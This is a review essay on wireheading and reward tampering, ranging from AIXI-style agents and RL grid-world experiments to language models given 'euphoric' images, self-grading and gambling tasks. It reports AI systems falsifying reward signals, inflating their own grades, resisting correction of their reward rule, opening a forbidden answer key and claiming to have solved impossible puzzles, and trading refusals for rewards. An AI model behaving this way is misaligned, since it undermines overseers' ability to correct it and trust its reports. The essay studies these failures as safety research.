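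Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, simulated similar opportunities to wirehead. They extended AIXIjs, the grid world in which a special tile lets an agent falsify its reward. Some of their new tiles changed the rule for calculating reward, and others made every square look like gold. Reward-maximising agents with too little computing power sometimes missed the opportunity to wirehead, but those that planned far enough ahead took it consistently.

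Majha and colleagues also consider basing rewards on an agent's beliefs, as Hibbard proposed. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt can close its eyes. If it is rewarded for believing that the room is clean, closing its eyes won't help, but it might edit the belief in its memory, which resembles a step in Yudkowsky's regress. The simulations didn't test this, and Majha and colleagues say it is unclear whether an agent that updates its beliefs by sound rules would have any incentive to edit them.

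### Designs that remove the incentive

The simplest solution would be to build an agent that wants vaccines instead of points. But its designers would have to define a vaccine in terms of the agent's internal picture of the world, which they may be unable to read if the agent is a neural network. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) therefore proposes an agent that people can still guide with rewards, but that treats each reward as evidence of what those people want.

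This isn't enough by itself, as one of their examples shows. A chess program assigns a probability of 2/3 that its goal should be to win and 1/3 that it should be to lose. It can either reach a neutral position, worth 0 in both cases, or lose on purpose, which is worth −1 if it should win and +1 if it should lose. Losing has an expected value of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the neutral position is better.

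But suppose the program can also rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. If it loses and observes a reward of 1, it will conclude that losing was the right goal, which makes losing worth 1. A program that foresees this will rig the sensor and lose on purpose.

Everitt and Hutter prevent this by restricting which actions the agent can take. For every situation, the agent makes two predictions, one of the reward it will observe and one of the reward its true goal would give. The predictions match when the sensor is honest. If the program loses with its sensor fixed at 1, it is certain to observe a reward of 1, but it thinks there is only a 1/3 chance that its true goal would give that reward. The agent may take only actions that keep the two predictions equal. Everitt and Hutter prove that the value of an action a then becomes:

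V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

Here B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, C(u) is the probability that u is the right goal, and u(s) is how good the state is by that goal. The sum covers all possible states and goals. The observed reward doesn't appear in the formula, so the agent has no reason to falsify it.

The agent can still learn from its rewards. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change your belief about whether there is milk, but seeing some should. Tampering with the sensor is like holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

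In a small simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state with a falsified sensor. The restricted agent usually had only states with unfalsified sensors to choose from. However, the proof covers an agent that takes a single action and receives a single reward. It also assumes that designers can give the agent two sets of beliefs that agree whenever the sensor is unfalsified, that at least one permitted action exists, and that only deliberate tampering by the agent can falsify the sensor. The agent could still wirehead by accident, or someone else could wirehead it.

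Everitt and colleagues compare several other designs using their world of rocks and diamonds. In one version, the designer wants diamonds, but the reward rule mistakenly gives reward for rocks. A user standing on the grid will correct the rule if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change the rule by stepping on certain tiles.

| Design | What the agent does | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
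| Maximises whatever reward it will observe | Makes the rule pay for both rocks and diamonds, then collects both | None that prevent tampering |
| Judges the future by its current rule and plans for changes to the rule | Avoids the user and collects rocks | The rule affects the world only through the agent's actions, scores only the state of the world and gives no clues about what will happen |
| Judges the future by its current rule and plans as if the rule won't change | Lets the user correct the rule and collects diamonds | The rule affects the world only through the agent's actions and scores only the state of the world |
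| Tries to learn the rule the user intends | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds | Designers can specify how the user's feedback relates to what the user wants |
| Follows the rule the user would have given it if it had acted in a fixed, safe way | Collects diamonds | The agent can predict what the user would have done |

The agent that avoids the user and the vaccine AI that refuses to rewire itself both judge a change to their goals by the goals they have now, but the first agent's goals are wrong. The reasoning that protects an agent from wireheading can therefore also make it resist correction. An agent that plans as if the rule won't change avoids this problem, because it sees nothing to gain by influencing the rule. But it also won't protect a good rule from accidental damage.

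The assumptions can fail in practice. If people can read the agent's reward rule, for example, the agent may change the rule to convince them that it will cooperate. An agent that tries to learn what the user intends may question the user forcefully, or ignore a genuine correction because it misjudges the evidence.

Everitt and colleagues consider two remedies for falsified observations. Designers could base the reward on everything the agent has done and observed, and give reward only while the agent follows a course of action known to complete the task. But anyone who could write such a rule could usually program the right actions directly. Designers could also base the reward on the agent's beliefs and have the agent plan as if its way of forming beliefs won't change. The agent would then have no incentive to tamper with its beliefs, but the reward rule would have to interpret them correctly.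 None of these designs helps designers decide what to reward.

### Does training with rewards make an agent want reward?

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that an agent that learns from rewards doesn't necessarily want them, because a reward strengthens whatever thoughts and decisions led to it. Suppose a person trains an AI by pressing a reward button whenever it puts trash in a can. The AI is probably thinking about trash when it does this, so the reward strengthens its tendency to look for trash and put it away.

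Later, the AI learns how the button works. It could press the button itself, but it predicts that this would make it care about pressing the button and stop putting trash away, so it refuses, for the same reason as the agent that counts vaccines. Turner thinks most people avoid wireheading in this way, because they have learned to care about other things, such as dogs.

Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this doesn't show they will seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets its reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also favours agents that seek red objects. Similarly, evolution selected animals for spreading their genes, but people don't make that their overriding aim.

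Some theorems guarantee that a learning program will find the behaviour with the highest reward. Turner argues that they require conditions that real agents don't meet, such as exploring every option. A person who met those conditions would cross the world to take cocaine if it was rewarding enough. He accepts that AIXI would wirehead, because its designers explicitly made it a reward maximiser. His argument therefore doesn't conflict with Ring and Orseau's results.

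Turner argues that an agent's earlier experience can determine whether wireheading appeals to it. If the trash-collecting AI happens to press the button early in training, the reward strengthens its tendency to press it again. Turner advises keeping the button away from the AI until it can predict what pressing it would do, just as parents should keep cocaine out of a crib. Two agents with the same design and foresight could therefore choose differently if one of them pressed the button too early. In a loose parallel, thirsty rats chose brain stimulation over water if they had just received stimulation.

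This matters more for an agent that never stops learning. *Two notions of a goal*, a response to Turner, points out that once an agent's training has ended, it only chooses actions. One accidental press therefore wouldn't change its goals. It could change what a person wants, because people keep learning from the results as they act.

Turner admits that some people value reward for its own sake. He thinks most people would rather feel the pleasure of eating pizza without eating it than eat it without the pleasure. He expects intelligent agents to have relatively weak desires for reward alongside stronger ones for other things. But the vaccine AI rewired itself even though it valued a point only 0.002 times as much as a vaccine, so a weak desire for reward is safe only if a huge amount of reward can't outweigh the agent's other desires.

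Part of Turner's argument is weaker for language models. Developers train them on a vast amount of text before training them with rewards, so they already have a concept of reward when the second stage begins. Their reasoning might involve reward from the start, and training could then strengthen that reasoning. Turner has since accepted this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

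Some critics say that language models already pursue reward, citing models that cheat on programming tests. Turner answers that a model can exploit a badly designed test without caring about the reward signal. A better experiment would make a model choose between completing a task without reward and getting the reward without completing the task. The model's written reasoning wouldn't be enough evidence, because it may write "to get a higher reward" when it means "to do well".

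In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic trained versions of Claude on tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat, then gave them a chance to edit their own reward function. The models edited it in well under 1% of trials. That supports Turner's view that training rarely makes reward itself the goal, but today's models are far more capable and might spot opportunities that those versions missed.

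## Can a limited reward still keep a learning program from its task?

Many programs simply learn by trial and error, without planning ahead or understanding their reward signal, but that signal can still interfere with their task. Researchers have offered such programs artificial drugs and reset buttons to see what they would learn to do. One researcher tested whether a firm limit on the total reward would keep a program working on its task.

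### A drug in the game of Snake

In 2018, Behzadan and colleagues asked when a learning program would start to behave like an addict. They used the video game Snake, in which the player steers a moving snake around a grid to eat seeds. Each seed makes the snake one cell longer, and the game ends when the snake hits a wall or itself. The researchers added a "drug" that gave k times as much reward as a seed but made the snake u cells longer. A program that ate it could gain reward quickly but would run out of room sooner.

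They defined addictive behaviour as the compulsive pursuit of short-term reward at the expense of total reward over the long term, and derived two conditions for it. The first is that k must be smaller than u, so that the drug pays less than seeds for the space it uses up. A drug that pays as much as six seeds but takes up the room of eight is a bad bargain in the long run. The second is that the drug's extra immediate reward must outweigh everything the program could still earn from seeds:

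(k − 1) / γ > n² − L

Here n is the width of the grid, L is the snake's starting length, and γ discounts later rewards, as in Redish's model. The right-hand side is the number of seeds needed to fill the board.

Behzadan and colleagues trained programs on an 8 × 8 grid with a starting length of 4 and a discount factor of γ = 0.9. In one version, the drug had no effect. In the others, it gave either 1.5 times the reward of a seed and added 4 cells of length, or 6 times the reward and added 8 cells. Programs scored clearly higher with the inactive drug than with an active one. Those with an active drug ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant.

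The third version doesn't meet the second condition, although the paper describes it as meeting both. The left-hand side is 5 / 0.9, or about 5.6, and the right-hand side is 60. To meet the condition, the drug's reward would have to be more than 55 times a seed's, and the drug would have to lengthen the snake by even more, so a single dose would almost fill the board. This doesn't invalidate the experimental result, because the condition is meant to be sufficient for addiction, not necessary.

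The result is still weak evidence of addiction. The drug was an ordinary reward with a delayed harm, and it lacked the endless surprise of the drug in Redish's model. The programs also encountered the drug at the start of training, so they had never learned to play well without it. Behzadan and colleagues suggest that the programs got stuck on a mediocre strategy and that more exploration might have fixed this.

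### A reward with a ceiling

One safeguard is to limit how much reward a program can collect. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, an essay on AI safety, argues that goals a program can satisfy are likely to be much safer than goals it maximizes without end. Hunger works roughly this way, since eating satisfies it.

Chase Metoyer tested this idea in *Satisfied, Not Solving*. His programs played DoorKey, a small grid game in which the player must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. A program receives a reward of almost 1 for reaching the goal quickly, and less for reaching it late. To speed up learning, Metoyer added a second reward.

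This second reward depends on three needs, which are to explore, to grasp something and to open something. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step. Seeing a new view lowers the first need by 0.1, picking up an object reduces the second to zero, and opening or closing the door does the same to the third. The program's drive, D, is the sum of the squared needs, and its reward is the fall in drive:

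D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

reward = D before the step − D after the step

At the start, D is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. If the program picks up the key, its need to grasp drops from 0.5 to 0, D falls to 0.50, and the program earns 0.25. If that need then grows back to 0.2, D rises by 0.04 and the program loses 0.04. Dropping the key and picking it up again only wins back that 0.04.

The same cancellation happens over a whole game. The rewards add up to (D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + (D₂ − D₃) and so on, where every term except the first and last cancels, so the total is the starting drive minus the final drive. The drive is a sum of squares and can't be negative, so the total can't exceed the starting drive of 0.75, however long the program plays and whatever it does. The limit also holds if later rewards count for less.

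### What happened when programs could reset their needs

DoorKey has a seventh action that normally does nothing. In some runs, Metoyer made it set all three needs to zero. Using it is wireheading in the strict sense, because it falsifies the information that the reward rule uses. The first use can give the full reward of 0.75, and each later use gives reward only for however much the needs have grown since the previous one.

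Each run trained a new program for 2 million steps. A run counted as solved if the program succeeded at least 90% of the time in the last tenth of training. The program solved DoorKey in 71 of 80 runs without the reset and in 2 of 80 with it. In a second game, where the program must fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball, the reset cut the number of solved runs from 20 of 20 to 0 of 20.

The programs that had the reset earned about 0.7, but they could have earned more by solving the game. A program that never solves it can earn at most 0.75. A program that presses the reset first and then takes a typical shortest route of 17 steps earns 0.75 for the press and about 0.8 for the goal, allowing for the delay. Metoyer calculated such totals for 200 random layouts of each game, and the best solving route he tried earned at least 1.46 on every layout.

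Those best routes use the reset once or twice. An early press brings relief sooner, and a press just before the goal can clear whatever has grown back. Both gains are small. In a simplified version of the game, perfect play earned only 0.01 to 0.05 more with the reset than without it. A reward maximiser that understood the game would therefore wirehead briefly and then open the door.

Nine runs failed without any reset, and in all nine the program was farming, repeatedly picking up and dropping the key. Farming became more common as needs grew back faster, rising from none of 20 runs at a slow rate to 18 of 20 at a much faster one. It was also a poor strategy, because it relieved one need while the other two climbed towards their maximum. In the second game, programs picked up the key repeatedly early in training, but almost all stopped, and every run without the reset solved the game.

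### A small charge restores the task

The needs themselves weren't harmful. The table compares DoorKey runs with the same random seeds and, where the program had needs, the same slow growth rate.

| What the program received | Runs solved, out of 20 | Share of steps spent on the reset |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the task only | 11 | – |
| Task reward and needs, no reset | 20 | – |
| Task reward and needs, free reset | 1 | 6.1% |
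| The same, with 0.01 charged per press | 3 | 4.3% |
| The same, with 0.1 charged per press | 20 | 1.0% |
| The same, with 1 charged per press | 20 | 0.0% |

The need signal helped when the program couldn't reset it, but was worse than no signal when it could. This comparison depends on a common training setting that rescales the program's feedback within each small batch of experience. Without that setting, programs that got only the task reward never solved DoorKey, so adding a resettable signal could hardly lower their performance.

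The programs seem to have learned faster because they were rewarded for picking up the key and opening the door, useful sub-goals that the designer had already identified. Metoyer expected needs that grow back to add urgency and speed up learning further, but programs learned about as fast when the needs never grew back.

A penalty of 0.1 works because most presses give very little reward. At the slow growth rate, each need rises by 1/160 per step. Ten steps after a reset, another press gives a reward of only about 0.01, and it takes about 30 steps for that reward to reach 0.1, so frequent pressing loses more reward than it gains. The penalty didn't remove the problem entirely. Programs still learned more slowly than without the reset, and in 7 of the 20 runs they pressed at least once per game on average.

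### Would a better reward resist the reset?

Metoyer had designed these needs by hand, so better-chosen needs might have worked. In a follow-up study, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026), a computer searched for rewards that helped programs learn. It tried 240 combinations of four needs, satisfied by seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping one, and opening or closing something. Each combination had its own weights and growth rates.

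With one of the rewards the search found, all 20 runs solved DoorKey, compared with 8 of 20 with the task reward alone. That reward also sped up learning in a harder game that the search had never used. But when Metoyer trained new programs with the same reward and a free reset, only 4 of 20 runs solved DoorKey, compared with 20 of 20 without the reset. Average success over all of training was 14% with the reset, lower than the 29% for programs with only the task reward.

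The search could not select for a reward that resisted the reset, because none of its training games included a reset. Metoyer recommends including any exploit that designers can foresee in the games they use to select a reward. That should help with known exploits, but it can't protect against one nobody has thought of.

### Programs that never learned the task

In the original study, the programs chose among their seven actions almost at random, rather than pressing the reset constantly like addicts or Olds's rats. A program acting completely at random would press the reset on 14% of steps. The trained programs pressed it on 6% to 10% of steps at the slow growth rate and on 19% to 27% at the faster rate. They picked up the key in most games but opened the door in only about one game in six.

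Metoyer suggests an explanation that he hasn't tested. Random play hits the reset about 91 times in a 640-step game, which is enough to keep all three needs low. A new program therefore collects most of the 0.75 before it has learned anything. After that, it can learn little from the need reward except when to press the reset, and the frequent small rewards may obscure the rare one for reaching the goal. When there is no reset, a program has to pick up the key and open the door to relieve two of the three needs.

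Abandoning a goal is different from never acquiring it. The thirsty rats that chose brain stimulation had already learned to press for water. To find out whether his programs had also abandoned a task they had learned, Metoyer looked at the 77 DoorKey runs that had reached the goal at least once but failed to solve the game. The program had partly learned the task and then got worse in only seven of these runs, and none of the seven had ever succeeded more than about 20% of the time. The rest had reached the goal by luck without learning how to do it again.

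A formal measure of goal-directedness supports this reading. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score an agent by how much better an observer can predict its choices by assuming it has a certain goal than by assuming it acts at random. A mouse that can go left or right scores 0.69 if it always moves towards the cheese, 0.19 if it does so 80% of the time, and 0 if it moves at random. With seven possible actions, the highest score is 1.95 per choice. Metoyer's figures for randomness imply that his typical program with the reset would score at most about 0.10 per choice, whatever goal the observer assumed.

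These programs therefore had no established goal for the reset to displace or corrupt. Their failure to meet the designer's goal of opening the door is still a practical problem, but they are a poor model of a person who drinks instead of going to work. They are more like a child who never learns to read because something easier is always available.

Language models can also miss a goal in this way, but because they stop exploring too soon, whereas Metoyer's programs stayed too random to learn the task. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained models on text versions of simple grid games in which the visible reward didn't fully match what the designers wanted. The models were competent from the start, so they quickly found a strategy that earned reward and settled on it before discovering the intended one. Encouraging them to act more randomly didn't solve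 the problem. In at least one game, the unwanted strategy also earned more of the visible reward, so the models had a reason to keep it that Metoyer's programs lacked.

### When a program does abandon its task

*A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Prasad, 2026) comes closer to showing real abandonment of the task. One of its grids has a goal in one corner and a "drug" tile in the opposite corner, which can give a bonus any number of times. Prasad trained programs without the bonus, then switched it on and continued training. After 300,000 more steps, they used the drug as heavily as programs trained with it from the start.

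These programs were following their reward. Twenty drug rewards of 0.05 add up to 1, the same as the reward for reaching a goal once, and the drug continues to provide reward after that. In Prasad's experiments, drug use rose sharply at a bonus of about 0.05.

When Prasad removed the bonus from the most heavily affected programs and kept training them, their drug use fell to zero. Programs that kept the bonus still spent 68% of their time on the drug tile. However, the programs in this test had trained with the drug from the start, so the result doesn't show that an earlier goal had survived their drug use.

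Prasad also tested a limited reward, with better results than Metoyer's. He rewarded programs for returning to a checkpoint, as a rough model of compulsive checking, and halved the reward with each return. The programs checked more when the reward was set higher, but they still completed their task at every level except the highest. The checking rewards could total 1.2 at that level, more than such a game usually gives for success, and only 0.8 at the next level down.

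A limit can protect a task, and its size may matter, but Metoyer's programs failed even though their limit of 0.75 was lower than the reward for prompt success. One difference is that a program can press a reset by accident anywhere, but has to travel back to a checkpoint. A limited reward may be more dangerous when a program can collect nearly all of it by acting randomly.

Explanations like this one call for caution, because nine of the 23 hypotheses Metoyer wrote down before running the relevant experiments failed. He wrongly expected a charge of 0.1 to leave the task unsolved in most runs, farming to spread to the second game, and at least a fifth of the 77 runs to show real learning followed by decline. His main result held up in both games, but he tested only small grid games and a single learning method with nearly the same settings throughout. One of those settings rewards a program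 for acting randomly, and changing it might change the outcome.

Metoyer's programs also had the reset from the start of training. A better test of whether a program abandons its task would add the reset only after the program could reliably open the door. Such a program would already be getting a reward of well over 1 per game, and it would lose about half of that if it stopped doing the task to press the reset. It might just press the reset once and continue to the goal.

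## Do language models seek pleasant inputs at the cost of other aims?

Metoyer's programs encountered the reset before they had learned anything else. But a language model can already write, reason and solve problems when it is offered a shortcut to reward, so it has abilities and aims that it could abandon. Researchers have offered language models images designed to please them, the power to grade their own work, and a slot machine. The models accepted all three, but in most of these experiments they had little else to do.

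### Measuring how well things are going for a model

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (Ren et al., 2026) measures "functional wellbeing". The center's summary defines this as behaviour that would indicate good or bad welfare in a being with clear moral status. The definition leaves open whether the model feels anything.

For the main measure, the researchers repeatedly describe two experiences, such as helping someone write a medical school acceptance letter and helping someone fabricate an insurance claim, and make the model pick one. From these choices they calculate a score for each experience, with a zero point that separates good from bad. They also ask the model to rate its happiness and calmness from 1 to 7, and they give it a tool for ending a conversation and record when it uses it. Across 56 models, these measures agreed more closely in larger models than in smaller ones.

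For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, conversations in which a user shares good personal news had the highest score, +2.30. Coding scored +0.70 and tedious tasks −0.33. Attempts to trick the model into breaking its safety rules had the lowest score, −1.63, below conversations with users in crisis (−1.34).

### Images and texts that raise the score

Ren and colleagues then looked for inputs that a model would prefer to almost anything else, and called them "euphorics". To make an image, a computer starts from random noise and adjusts every pixel slightly to raise the model's preference score, repeating this step 500 times. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a walk-through of the paper, reports that for one model, Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, the score started at about −2, passed that of the best natural image after about 75 steps and levelled off near +4.5.

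A person looking at the finished image sees coloured static. The models describe kittens, baby pandas, or a smiling woman holding a laughing baby.

Words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, so the researchers used reinforcement learning to make euphoric texts. They rewarded a program for writing text that the model preferred in hypothetical comparisons. The Center for AI Safety reproduces one text, which describes sunlight through leaves, children's laughter, freshly baked bread and a loved one's hand.

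The optimisation used only forced choices, but with euphoric images the models' ratings of their own wellbeing also rose, from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, and their writing became more cheerful. The share of test conversations that weren't clearly negative rose from 79.3% to 96.3%. Unlike Niven's wirehead, the models still did their work. Their scores on five standard tests, which cover general knowledge, mathematics, conversation, following instructions and programming, showed no meaningful drop.

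More worryingly, when models ranked 30 images together with 644 written descriptions, they placed the euphoric images above 97% to 100% of the descriptions, including one in which cancer is cured. In some contrived comparisons, models also chose a euphoric text over saving a human life.

### Coming back to the same option

Ren and colleagues tested whether models would seek out euphorics by having them choose among four unlabelled options 100 times. One option always led to a euphoric image, one to a pleasant natural image, one to an unpleasant natural image, and one to an image optimised to be as unwelcome as possible. Each model had to try every option once in the first four rounds and then chose freely.

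A model choosing at random would pick the euphoric option 25% of the time. Qwen 2.5 VL 32B picked it 61% of the time, Qwen 3 VL 32B 78% and Qwen 2.5 VL 72B 82%. A model that picked it whenever it was free to choose would have reached about 97%, so even Qwen 2.5 VL 72B sometimes chose other options. The models also rated the euphoric images highly, so they showed no sign of the split between wanting and liking seen in some experiments on rats and people.

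But the models didn't give up any work by choosing the euphoric option, because the alternatives were only other images. On the capability tests, the model had work to do, but it already had the image and didn't have to give up any work to get it. Similarly, Rossi and Stutz's rats neglected food only when they had to press for the current. The two main findings about euphorics are therefore compatible, but neither experiment tested whether models would give up other aims to get them. A better test would replace one of the pleasant pictures with the task the user had asked for.

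The closest thing to a test of this question involved refusals. Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, reports that models became more willing to accept requests they would normally refuse if the researchers promised them more euphorics. The effect was limited, but the models did partly give up another aim to get the images.

### A new goal, a learned preference or a trick?

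The experiments don't show a lasting change of goal. The researchers optimised the image and didn't change the model's weights, so a new conversation would start from the same state as the first. The model's goals could still be corrupted within a single conversation, but that should also change its behaviour on tasks unrelated to the image, and the capability tests found no difference in how well it performed.

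More plausibly, the models learned during the conversation where to find something they already preferred. *Deconstruct* (2026), a language model's commentary on the paper, makes this argument and quotes the paper's definition of a "functional analog of addiction", which requires a strong preference for the euphoric over all alternatives and exposure that "increases the desire for further exposure". The four-option experiment supports the first part but is weaker evidence for the second, because a model will choose the euphoric option more often as it learns which one it is, even if its desire for the image stays the same. Researchers could separate learning from growing desire by telling the model at the start what each option does. If it still chose the euphoric more and more often, exposure itself would be strengthening the preference, roughly as in Redish's model of cocaine.

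The images may also simply exploit a flaw in the model. Researchers have known since 2013 that tiny changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it, and the method for making euphorics comes from that work. A euphoric image made for one model has little or no effect on another, which suggests that it depends on peculiarities of the first model.

Ren and colleagues can reply that a mere trick should raise only the score it was designed to raise, whereas self-reports and writing changed as well. That is reasonable, but the measures could also change together because they all respond to what the static looks like to the model. If it looks like a garden full of kittens, the model may write cheerfully afterwards for the same reason it would after seeing a photograph of kittens.

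The comparison with saving a life deserves the most scepticism, because the model was choosing between two pieces of text and nobody's life depended on the answer. Forced choices also hide indifference. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends", between 48% and 100% of each model's answers were neutral. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, varied the details of such choices and concluded that earlier work had probably overstated how coherent models' values are, though models given time to reason were less incoherent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that one model's repeated choices may follow several rankings rather than one.

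The four-option experiment is less vulnerable to these criticisms. A model that was indifferent or kept switching between rankings would be unlikely to choose the same unlabelled option 82 times in 100. The preference seems real, at least as a pattern of behaviour, but it is much less certain what the models would sacrifice for it in practice.

A related series of experiments shows how such choices can mislead. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg found a pattern of internal activity in language models that responds to harm aimed at the model itself, and called it a pain direction. When they artificially strengthened it, models that had almost never harmed the user chose a harmful option in 25% to 75% of trials. According to *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), later versions of the work report that these choices don't track whether a button offers relief. They had looked like seeking comfort at the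 user's expense because the first version of the button task described some harmful buttons as relieving the model's pain.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* repeated part of the test. In 48.0% of trials with the pain pattern strengthened, a model pressed a "relief" button that deleted all of the user's files, compared with 3.5% of trials without the strengthening. After pressing a harmful button, it mentioned pain only 5.8% of the time. Strengthening the pattern clearly changed what the model did, but apparently not because the model wanted relief. Wanting pleasure could likewise be the wrong explanation for why models choose euphorics.

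### Expressing a feeling or playing a character

Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who works on the moral status of AI, told Gioino that the study was "really interesting" but left open whether AI systems can have welfare at all and, if so, whether a model's apparent feelings belong to the system or to a character it is playing. A model that writes "I'm happy to help" may be representing what a helpful assistant would feel, just as a novelist can write a convincing scene of grief while feeling cheerful.

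Sebo sees two risks in taking the results literally. People might treat the assistant character's apparent interests as strong evidence that current systems are conscious. They might also protect the wrong thing by giving the character what it seems to want without asking what, if anything, is good or bad for the system behind it. He would take functional wellbeing seriously as a first step, "without taking it literally yet".

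The way companies train models gives some support to his worry. They reward models for sounding helpful and emotionally appropriate, and repeatedly train them to refuse attempts to get around their safety rules. That may be why Gemini 3.1 Pro scored such attempts below conversations with people in crisis. Ren accepts that training could explain much of the pattern, but he told Gioino that models also show traits that, as far as he knows, no lab trains for, such as preferring a smaller sum of money now to a larger one later. This doesn't settle the matter, because models could have learned impatience from human writing, which contains many examples of it.

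Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that AI welfare is "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning talk produced without regard for whether it is true. They argue that a developer's choices shape both the model and the signs of its welfare, so ordinary training can create or remove the evidence. When a model scores badly on a welfare measure, nothing happens in the outside world comparable to the software crashes that bad coding eventually causes.

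In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) defend the concept of functional welfare but want it to predict more of a model's behaviour. They argue that a model's preference for one kind of conversation over another tells us little about how it will behave on a task or whether it will break rules. They think researchers should attribute a functional welfare state to a model only if several measures change together and the state also predicts behaviour in new settings. If training seems to have changed the state, the trained and untrained models should also differ when they continue exactly the same conversation.

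Researchers tested whether frustration made Google's Gemma 3 27B more likely to misbehave. After rejecting its answers seven times, they gave it a chance to misbehave, for instance by opening a forbidden answer key or claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle. It misbehaved 65% of the time, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies. Almost all of the increase came from opening the answer key. Internal signs of frustration and desperation predicted the misbehaviour, but strengthening the desperation pattern didn't cause any more of it, and the model did no worse on an unrelated arithmetic task.

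The results are preliminary and come from one model. But they answer part of Xiao and colleagues' objection, because opening a forbidden file is behavior that can be observed independently of the welfare measures. No comparable result yet exists for euphorics during ordinary work. The comparison with drugs would be much stronger if a model started skipping the tests on its code when offered the chance to see another euphoric image.

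### Models that mark their own work

David Africa and Hans Ting gave models control of their reward signal. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, a model does a task and then grades its own answer from 0 to 1. If that grade is also its reward in training, the model can earn the maximum by writing "1", regardless of the answer's quality.

They prove that inflating the grade pays better than doing the task under three assumptions: inflating always earns the full reward of 1, honest work earns at most some amount r that is less than 1, and the opportunity to inflate never goes away. Suppose rewards lose a tenth of their value with each round of delay, so γ = 0.9. Inflating in every round is then worth

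1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ) = 10

If honest work earns at most r = 0.2, a model that works honestly for one round and inflates from then on gets at most 0.2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2, which is 1 − r = 0.8 less than the 10 it would get by inflating from the start. This difference doesn't depend on the discount, so a more patient model has just as much reason to inflate. The difference disappears only if honest work can earn a perfect grade. Self-grading is therefore riskiest on hard tasks, where an honest grade would be lowest.

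Africa and Ting tested this on two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. Each model trained for 500 rounds under one of three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Does the model grade itself? | What sets its reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside measure of the answer |
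| Honest | Yes | The same outside measure, ignoring the grade |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

When Llama's grades of its own summaries set its reward (Selfgrade), the reward climbed to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. Accuracy was about 0.20 in the Control condition, where the grades didn't affect the reward. The average grade exceeded average accuracy by about 0.92 in Selfgrade and about 0.55 in Control, so more than half of the gap on summaries was ordinary overconfidence, and letting the model set its own reward added roughly 0.37. On film reviews, the Selfgrade gap was only about 0.20. In Control, models didn't overrate themselves on reviews or arithmetic, where an answer is plainly right or wrong.

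The summary figures probably exaggerate the overconfidence. The outside measure counted how many words and phrases a summary shared with a reference version, so a good summary in different words would score low. A model that gave itself 0.7 for a decent summary might be more accurate than the measure. This doesn't affect the comparison between arrangements, because each used the same measure.

Giving the top grade for nothing is wireheading in the strict sense, since the grade is the reward signal and it no longer indicates good work. The models didn't have to hack anything, because the researchers had given them control of the grade. They didn't need to understand this setup either, because training strengthened the habit of writing high grades.

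Llama mostly stopped doing the task, whereas Mistral still got about 75% of its sums right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable model may treat honest work and inflation as two sources of reward that it can add together. A simpler explanation is that the training didn't discourage arithmetic that Mistral could already do. Correct answers neither raised nor lowered its reward, because it could write "1" after any answer, right or wrong. Inflating a grade takes a model almost no time, unlike a rat's pressing of the pleasure lever, so the task suffers here mainly because correct answers are no longer rewarded.

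Ignoring the self-grade removed the incentive to inflate it in these experiments. Africa and Ting warn that this may not be enough for a model that understands its situation, because such a model could inflate its grades to influence whether people trust or use it. Their models were small and the cheating was simple, so the experiments can't show how likely that is.

### Models that gamble

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave models money and let them play a slot machine, choose between investments, or spin a "mystery wheel". The models could stop at any point, and a game ended if they ran out of money. The researchers measured what share of its balance a model bet, how often it made extreme bets, and whether it bet a larger share after a loss, which clinicians call loss chasing.

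Two kinds of freedom made the models more reckless. They took more risks when they could choose the size of their bets than when bets were fixed, even when the largest allowed bet was the same. When the prompt asked them to set their own profit goal, bankruptcies roughly doubled, a larger effect than telling them to maximise their reward had. The models also shifted their goals, much as a person might plan to stop at $150, reach it, and then decide to aim for $200. Their written reasoning often resembled a gambler's, with talk of winning back losses.

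A player can bet a larger share of her balance after a loss without changing her behaviour. If she starts with $100 and bets $10 each time, her first bet is 10% of her balance, but after five losses the same bet is 20%. Lee and colleagues corrected for the balance when they looked for signs of risk-taking inside Gemma and LLaMA, two open models whose internal activity they could record.

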